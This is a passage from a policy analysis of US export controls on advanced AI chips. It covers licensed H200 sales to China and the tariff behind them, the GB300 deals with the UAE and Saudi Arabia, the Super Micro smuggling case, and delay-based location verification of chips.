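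The condition on model weights is unusual, since BIS had stopped enforcing the broader weights control in the AI diffusion rule. It is also hard to apply, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and BIS does not explain whether a company that rents licensed chips may publish its weights.

As with the remote access rule, none of the conditions concerns whether a model trained on the chips is dangerous.

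### How the government collects 25 percent

The government collects the money through an import tariff rather than a fee in the BIS rule. Trump proclaimed the tariff on January 14, one day before the rule took effect. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule.

An H200 bound for China takes a roundabout route:

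1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia imports it into the United States, because the rule favors only exports from there and requires a test there.
3. Nvidia pays a tariff of 25 percent of the chip's value on entry.
4. The laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its license.

A chip imported at a declared value of $30,000, for example, would incur a $7,500 tariff. The government's share of the final sale could differ somewhat, since the declared value need not equal the price the Chinese customer pays.

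The tariff applies to few other chips. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts imports for American data centers, research, repairs, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the usual refund of duties on imported goods that a company later exports. With drawback, Nvidia could have reclaimed the tariff as soon as it exported the chips to China.

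### The legal doubt

The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 was difficult to reconcile with either the Constitution or the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Act, which gives BIS most of its authority over exports, forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The companies agreed to pay in order to get licenses, so the payment looks a lot like a charge for those licenses, although the government could argue that the companies' agreement made it neither a tax nor an application fee.

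The tariff is easier to defend. Formally, Nvidia pays it for importing goods, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. A challenger could reply that the tariff works like a tax on exports, because the government makes Nvidia import the chips, exempts nearly everyone who keeps them in the country, and refuses the normal refund when they leave.

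The national security finding behind the tariff also applies poorly to these sales. In his proclamation, Trump says the United States relies too much on foreign factories for the chips it needs, but an H200 that stops in the country for testing on its way to China does not add to that reliance.

Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue, because a company that wants to sell in China would rather pay 25 percent than lose its license. Even if the payment is legal, it gives the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

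### What BIS approved and what reached China

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the scale of the approvals public on November 19, 2026, by releasing licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

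Some companies had approval to buy from both Nvidia and AMD. Tencent had approval for about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and, through a subsidiary called Orient Power Holdings, about as many from AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports a similar split for ByteDance. The ride-hailing company Didi had approval for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips.

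If all 879,868 chips were H200s, their combined computing power would be about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times the diffusion rule's three-year cap for a country such as Poland.

However, an approval only permits a company to ship. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May 11, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies often leave licenses unused. In 2021, the Commerce Department said that exporters used only around half of their licenses, according to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021).

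On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies had sold "a small quantity of chips" to China and Hong Kong. He added that BIS had refused some purchase orders and that buyers had to accept inspections. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that he did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

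Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter ended October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, and Nvidia has not said how much came from the H200.

Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter. Another source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Both figures appear in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

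| Stage | Number of chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies requested | 3.4 million | December 2025–May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025–May 2026 |
| Companies had shipped | None of those approved | May 11, 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s, according to unnamed sources | Early November 2026 |
| Large internet companies had obtained | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies, according to an unnamed source | Early November 2026 |

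The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If 600,000 chips brought in $2.4 billion, each sold for only $4,000. An eight-chip H200 server sold for around $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and at half that price, 128,000. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter or not recorded them yet, but the sources may also have overstated the stockpile.

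### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

The Chinese government had its own rules on who could buy the H200. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy a limited number to train models. The total might be less than 200,000 chips, under a quarter of what BIS had approved. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

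Demand was much higher than this. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities were also arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. She spoke a day after BIS released the remote access rule and five days after Huang resigned over a scandal, though the board later reinstated him.

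The halt probably had little immediate effect on deliveries. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that China had already largely refused the chips. The January rule remains in place, so other companies can still apply and Nvidia could resume sales. But Eastland reported in Bloomberg on December 4 that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for the annual defense bill.

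### The case for selling

Huang's main argument is that the United States benefits when other countries build their AI on American technology. He made this the first of his principles for American leadership in his December 3 written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He has compared it to the dollar's role in world trade. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

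The argument depends on software as well as chips. Developers write and tune their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's chips means redoing part of that work. A company has little reason to do so unless it can't buy Nvidia chips. It then becomes a customer of Huawei, and its engineers help find and fix faults in Huawei's products, which leaves Huawei with more money and a better product to sell in other countries. Huang has called the controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's leading Chinese rival.

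David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI at the White House, took a similar position. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes him as the leader of a technology-industry camp in the administration that believed the controls were largely ineffective and reduced American companies' earnings. Kessler also defended the H200 decision, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

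The earnings matter because chip companies spend part of them on research. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of the controls to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and argues that smaller research budgets will hurt American companies for a decade. It also objects that US policy ignores the medical and environmental benefits of AI in China and has led China to restrict critical minerals in retaliation.

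In 2026, Nvidia had little need for Chinese sales to fund its research. When the remote access rule came out, Kress said it would not reduce total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can replace lost Chinese customers with others. The funding argument would be stronger if demand fell, or if Nvidia had older chips that only Chinese companies still wanted.

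### The case against

Opponents of the sales argue that computing power is the resource China lacks most. A witness from FDD (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that China had excellent engineers, plenty of data, cheap electricity and attractive AI products, but he called access to the best chips America's "ace card". On this view, selling the H200 relieves the one shortage that Chinese companies cannot soon fix themselves. Feith (2026) made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June, describing Huawei as far behind Nvidia in both the power and the number of its chips.

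Chinese companies' behavior supports the claim that they are short of computing power. They are paying three times as much for an aging chip, which they would be unlikely to do if they had adequate substitutes. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

The H200 still poses a risk despite being two generations old, because a developer with enough older chips can train a strong model, although it needs more electricity and more equipment to connect them. The relevant comparison for Chinese buyers is with the chips they could otherwise get, and FDD considers the H200 far more advanced than any Chinese competitor.

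The other main objection is that the sales could help China's military. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing targets, and FDD warns that the Chinese military could use licensed H200s directly. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said, "We are arming China by selling these chips" (RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026)).

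FDD and McCaul are concerned about the buyers' military connections. Neither identifies a licensed H200 in military use, which the January rule prohibits. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies. It added Alibaba in June 2026, after BIS had approved chip sales to the company. The January rule does not automatically exclude companies on this list, because it uses the Entity List and BIS's own definitions of military users.

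The Cairo Review essay disagrees and describes all the leading Chinese AI developers as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon's list casts some doubt on this, although a listing does not prove that a company's chips serve the armed forces. BIS would have difficulty detecting a forbidden use inside a data center in China, because it depends on inspections that may not have happened.

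FDD also disputes that sales make China dependent. It argues that Beijing is using the H200 to relieve pressure on its AI companies while its own chip industry catches up, and that Beijing can stop buying whenever it likes.

### Testing the dependence argument

Huang's argument holds only if Chinese companies prefer American chips and their government lets them buy enough to hold back Chinese suppliers. China's response to the H20 and H200 supports the first condition and mostly contradicts the second.

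The Chinese government resisted from the start. After the H20 reversal in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials quickly directed developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Lutnick's wording was especially offensive in a country that remembers the opium trade, but any Chinese government would have noticed the strategy behind it.

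The H200 offer went much the same way at first. By January 2026, Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the chip and outmaneuvering the American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

When Beijing did allow purchases, it limited them in a way that protected Chinese chipmakers. Companies could use some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but were supposed to run their models on Chinese processors where possible. Inference continues for as long as people use a model, so this policy gives Huawei a large and steady market. It fits FDD's view that Beijing is using the imports to gain time much better than Huang's view that buying US chips makes China dependent on them.

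Chinese companies would have chosen differently. They may have ordered more than two million H200s, according to press reports cited in a January letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. These orders are the best evidence for Huang's view, because they suggest that Chinese developers still want Nvidia chips even when they can't have the best ones.

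Huang could also argue that the controls made Beijing cautious. The United States cut off sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, which gave China good reason not to rely on American chips. China's behavior after 2022 does not show how it would have acted without the controls. But China was already working toward self-sufficiency during the first Trump administration, years before the AI chip controls. Reopening sales now would not erase China's experience of being cut off, and Congress or a later president could reverse the policy again.

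Chinese dependence on US chips gives the United States leverage only if it can credibly threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei. The argument for sales is more convincing when the aim is to deny Huawei revenue, which requires no threat, but Beijing's limits on purchases of US chips protect that revenue too.

The large influx of licensed chips that opponents feared had not happened by November 2026 either. Beijing's import limits did more to prevent it than the January rule, and Beijing could lift them. If the stockpile in Hong Kong is close to its reported size, the Chinese government can admit hundreds of thousands of H200s when it chooses, and a new US export ban would not recover them.

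## Licensed chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

While Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200, the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted as many American AI chips as they could get. In November 2025, the Trump administration let one state-backed company in each country buy Nvidia's GB300. This chip is from the Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200, and the administration has refused to let Nvidia sell it to China. The administration negotiated with each Gulf government separately, and most of the terms are secret.

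### Why the Gulf needs licenses and what it offers

The UAE needed licenses under the 2023 rule because BIS had placed it in Country Group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. For AI chips, the main worry was that they would end up in China. The United States had prohibited major exports of these chips to Gulf states for that reason, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

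The Gulf states have cheap energy, available land and a great deal of capital. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). American cloud companies would also gain a base close to new customers, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

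### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, presented plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, the largest outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

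That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

Saudi Arabia set up a company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to supply it with an initial 18,000 GB300 chips. The two companies planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, which TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* says would take several hundred thousand chips.

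### From announcement to delivery

These plans still required permission to export. BIS first approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in projects in the UAE. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, worth roughly $1 billion per company.

If each GB300 is counted as one B300, each approval came to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country over three years, before any increase for assurances. The companies' plans were still much larger. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain had said earlier the same day that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

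The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on May 8, 2026, that the first batch of chips had arrived (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)).

Two months later, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the largest buyers in the UAE. Its rule of July 10, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the country out of the missile group and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies. The rule sets no limit on how many advanced chips the following buyers can import without a license:

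- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.

Other companies in the UAE still need licenses, including Aleria, which agreed in March 2026 to buy Blackwell systems from Nvidia. BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

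If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by the April deadline, they must apply to keep their status. BIS does not explain what becoming a US company involves. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Becoming a US company might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the company to American owners.

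Saudi Arabia got no equivalent rule, so Humain still depends on licenses, but it has working systems with both Nvidia and AMD chips. In October 2026, it announced an order for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, with 6,000 Blackwells due by the end of the year and 21,000 chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation due from mid-2027 (EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026)). Humain's approval covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The order has fewer chips than that, but the Rubin chips are more powerful, so Humain may need another license to receive them all.

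| Buyer | Approval | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | Licenses for Microsoft, Oracle and others by November 2025 | Eight companies import without a license |
| G42 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, November 2025 | Imports without a license until April 6, 2027 |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, November 2025 | Still needs licenses |

War may delay the Abu Dhabi campus more than licensing does. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed officials and executives, that the UAE is now planning several smaller, better protected sites instead of one large campus. Al Otaiba said in May that the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon".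 In October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described that capacity as expected that year.

### Conditions on the sales

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies when the department announced the approvals. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people familiar with the agreements declined to describe the security conditions.

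Some of the terms are known in outline. The computing power on the Abu Dhabi campus is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The US and UAE governments promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, and the US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia both include terms against diversion. Khaleej Times reports that the UAE had to create a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the chips under joint oversight with the United States.

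G42 had already promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Its promise to divest from Huawei made possible a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft in 2024. Humain has publicly promised not to buy from Huawei.

In return, the UAE invests in American data centers, energy and chip factories. Core42, for example, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. It is unclear how closely the chip sales depend on these investments. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know how the agreements between the two governments are linked.

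The July rule makes the security conditions harder to trace. BIS can attach conditions to a license, but G42 no longer needs one, and the rule sets no security standard or reporting duty specifically for the chips G42 imports. If the conditions of November 2025 still bind G42 on new shipments, they must do so through agreements that are not public. BIS kept its general restrictions on certain uses and users.

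### The case for the deals

Supporters argue that the sales tie the region to American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the institute, says a "lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf would make it difficult for a later Congress or administration to reverse course completely.

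This argument is stronger for the UAE than for China. Huang argued for selling chips to China, but the Chinese government restricted purchases to protect its own chipmakers. The UAE has no comparable chip industry to protect, and Al Otaiba says the country is "all in on American tech". The United States also got G42 to break with Huawei, partly because it controlled something G42 wanted.

But the break with China is incomplete. Two Emirati state funds, Adia and Mubadala, still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, according to the researcher June Park in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The promises made by G42 and Humain do not bind other companies in their countries.

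The ties also give the Gulf some influence over the US government. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. American companies and investors stand to lose money if the US cuts off the chips, so a threat to do so is less believable.

### Diversion and rented access

Some Trump administration officials worried that chips or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit China's military. Chips could be diverted through the UAE, for example, which is a major shipping hub. BIS acknowledges the risk that illicit buyers will exploit the country's transport network.

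BIS replies that the UAE has its own effective export controls and that an American export control officer stationed there works with local authorities. Park says it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Chips in a few large data centers are also easier to count than chips spread among many small buyers. But the first G42 and Humain approvals are only a year old, and outsiders cannot see what the companies report to BIS. The lack of a public case against either company would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

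Chinese companies could also rent the chips without moving them. The promise to reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for approved providers helps only if those providers turn Chinese customers away. The remote access rule of November 2026 sets a firmer limit. It requires a supplier to get a license if the supplier knows that G42 will exceed the rule's threshold for Chinese customers, which about 223 B300s would exceed. This applies even though G42 can normally import chips without a license, because the July rule does not exempt it from BIS's controls on end uses and end users, which include the new restriction.

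### Model weights and frontier training

To run its models on Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have to store copies of the model weights there, where someone might steal them. Now that the diffusion rule's security standards are gone, the weights' security depends on the companies and on whatever the unpublished agreements require. Stan describes missile and drone strikes on Gulf data centers, but such strikes can only destroy chips and do not give the attacker a model.

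G42 or Humain could also train its own frontier models. Even if 35,000 GB300s were only as fast as H100s, they could reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days at full rated speed. The GB300 is much faster than the H100, although real training runs do not reach the rated speed.

American safety rules would not automatically apply to a model trained in Abu Dhabi. This matters less for now because the federal reporting requirement for large training runs is no longer in force. But if Congress passed a new safety law, the United States could enforce it directly against a data center in Texas, while in the UAE it would need the host government's cooperation or conditions attached to the chips.

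G42's business plan makes such oversight less likely. The company sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments and sensitive industries keep legal control over the systems they run on its chips. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, describes the pitch as "we are not subject to US laws". If G42 became an American company, US courts could order it to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. The clause in the July rule could therefore give the US government more legal control over G42 while making the company's service less attractive to those customers.

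### Governing by individual deal

A negotiated deal can obtain concessions that a general rule cannot. The diffusion rule could have capped the UAE's chips, but a cap would not have made G42 cut ties with Huawei or brought investment to the United States. In a deal, BIS can fit the conditions to one company and change them as it learns more. The April 2027 expiry date also gives BIS a reason to review G42's conduct and lets it withhold renewal if it finds a problem.

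The main weakness is that nobody outside the negotiations can tell what standard a country has to meet. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 are for data centers owned by American companies, and the rest are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. QAI's share is almost three times what Humain received a year earlier. There may be good reasons for the larger share, but without published criteria, neither Congress nor a competing buyer can check whether security was one of them.

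BIS justified the July rule partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. These are reasons to reward an ally, but they are weak evidence of how well G42 protects its chips. BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment. The Commerce Secretary has to consult only the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser before adding another company to the license-free list, and not the Defense or Energy departments.

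Both sides can also reopen the terms. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington could use G42's renewal to bargain over the $1.4 trillion investment pledge or seek a stake in the company. Humain's position is even less secure because BIS can revoke its license for a particular product or user. This gives the United States leverage, but it can also give up safeguards in the same negotiation.

Finally, secret terms make it hard to rule out private gain. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. The purchase alone does not prove that it did, and the administration also had strategic and commercial reasons to approve the sales. If there were a published standard, investigators could compare the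 UAE's treatment against it. Without one, they have to reconstruct the reasons for the approvals from private negotiations. Congress also has limited direct power over the licenses, which the executive branch controls.

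## Smuggling and the technology for verifying where chips are

A license controls where a chip goes only if the buyer tells the truth about its destination. Smugglers typically buy restricted chips through a company in a third country, which then ships them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that he had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion.

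Location verification means confirming where an exported chip is, through inspections, records or signals from the chip. BIS has long relied on inspections and records. Signals from the chip are newer, and Nvidia plans to require some foreign customers to run software that uses them.

### Estimates of the scale

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

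C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked instead for individual transactions. It identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that moved through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that is under investigation for suspected diversion and denies wrongdoing. The $13.4 million is best read as a minimum because it covers only shipments the investigators could identify. At $37,500 per chip, the price of an H200 in a server on China's unofficial market in late 2025, it would buy about 360 chips. The shipments probably contained more than that, because some of the chips were older, cheaper models.

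Researchers can also count the chips whose owners they know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Many of these are probably held legally, but public information cannot rule out smuggling on the scale of the higher estimates.

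The middle estimate of 140,000 is about a sixth of the number BIS had approved for China by May 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, the government's licensing decisions could affect China's chip supply more than a year of smuggling does. However, smuggled chips can be better than licensed ones. The largest criminal case to date includes Nvidia's B200, and BIS still presumes denial of license applications for that chip.

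### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies two of them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor whom the indictment describes as a broker and "fixer".

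Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, many assembled in the United States, and other parties then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

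At $37,500 per chip, $510 million would be about 13,600 chips, and $2.5 billion about 67,000. These figures are rough because the servers contained several kinds of chips and the price is from a different market. But the allegation makes an annual total in the tens of thousands of chips plausible and suggests that C4ADS found only a small part of the trade.

The indictment also describes how the men deceived an inspector. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. Sun and another broker had allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of nonworking replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Surveillance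 cameras recorded the preparations.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Chang is a fugitive, and the charges against him and Liaw remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

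### What BIS can trace and inspect

Huang blamed the smuggling on a complicated supply chain, in which chips leave through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. It sells others to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or to a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world.

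Each sale makes responsibility harder to establish. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia or a server maker is not liable for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is also bound by US export rules, but BIS may need another government's help to see its records, and US prosecutors may need to have its managers extradited.

BIS has little money for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which has to cover all of its work, not only chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would still leave BIS short of resources, and they describe its technology as outdated. In the Super Micro case, a single buyer allegedly spent more than five times the requested budget on servers in two years.

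An inspector also needs to know which chips should be in the building. BIS can learn from license applications and export filings how many chips a buyer has received, but not how many it still has. BIS does not generally require companies to keep inventory logs. It did require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in its validated end-user program, which it has since revoked.

Even a good list would not have been enough in the Super Micro case, because the replicas reportedly had serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people they meet, test whether the equipment works, and check the labels for tampering. For a stronger check, they suggest switching on a chip and having it prove its identity cryptographically. The same function makes it possible to check a chip remotely.

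### How a delay limits the distance

Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key, which they can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. Delay-based location verification combines this signature with a time measurement:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
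2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The server checks the signature. Because the number is new, the chip cannot have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

The signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers the distance twice. This gives an upper limit:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

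Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. A very cautious verifier could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers a second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

The chip may be much closer than 1,000 kilometers, because it needs time to sign the number and cables rarely follow a straight line. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for only 6, and the chip is within 600 kilometers. If the server does not know how long signing took, it can only conclude that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers.

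A short delay therefore proves that a chip is nearby, but a long delay does not prove that it is far away. The table gives examples for a landmark server in Singapore, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from the nearest part of China.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fiber | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
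| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Singapore, southern China or many other places |

The chip that sent the 30-millisecond reply may be across the street from the server, in a data center with a slow connection. An honest operator can usually fix this by improving the connection or using a closer server. If the operator can't produce a short delay from any server near the declared site, BIS has a reason to investigate, but it doesn't have evidence of a crime.

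The method works best where the permitted location is far from China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Signing the reply could take up much of that time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. Using several servers also narrows down the chip's location, since the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each one.

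Based on estimates by Brass and Aarne, developing the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million, and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is half a percent of what the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly spent on Super Micro servers. These estimates exclude the people who would investigate suspicious results, who could cost BIS more than the technology.

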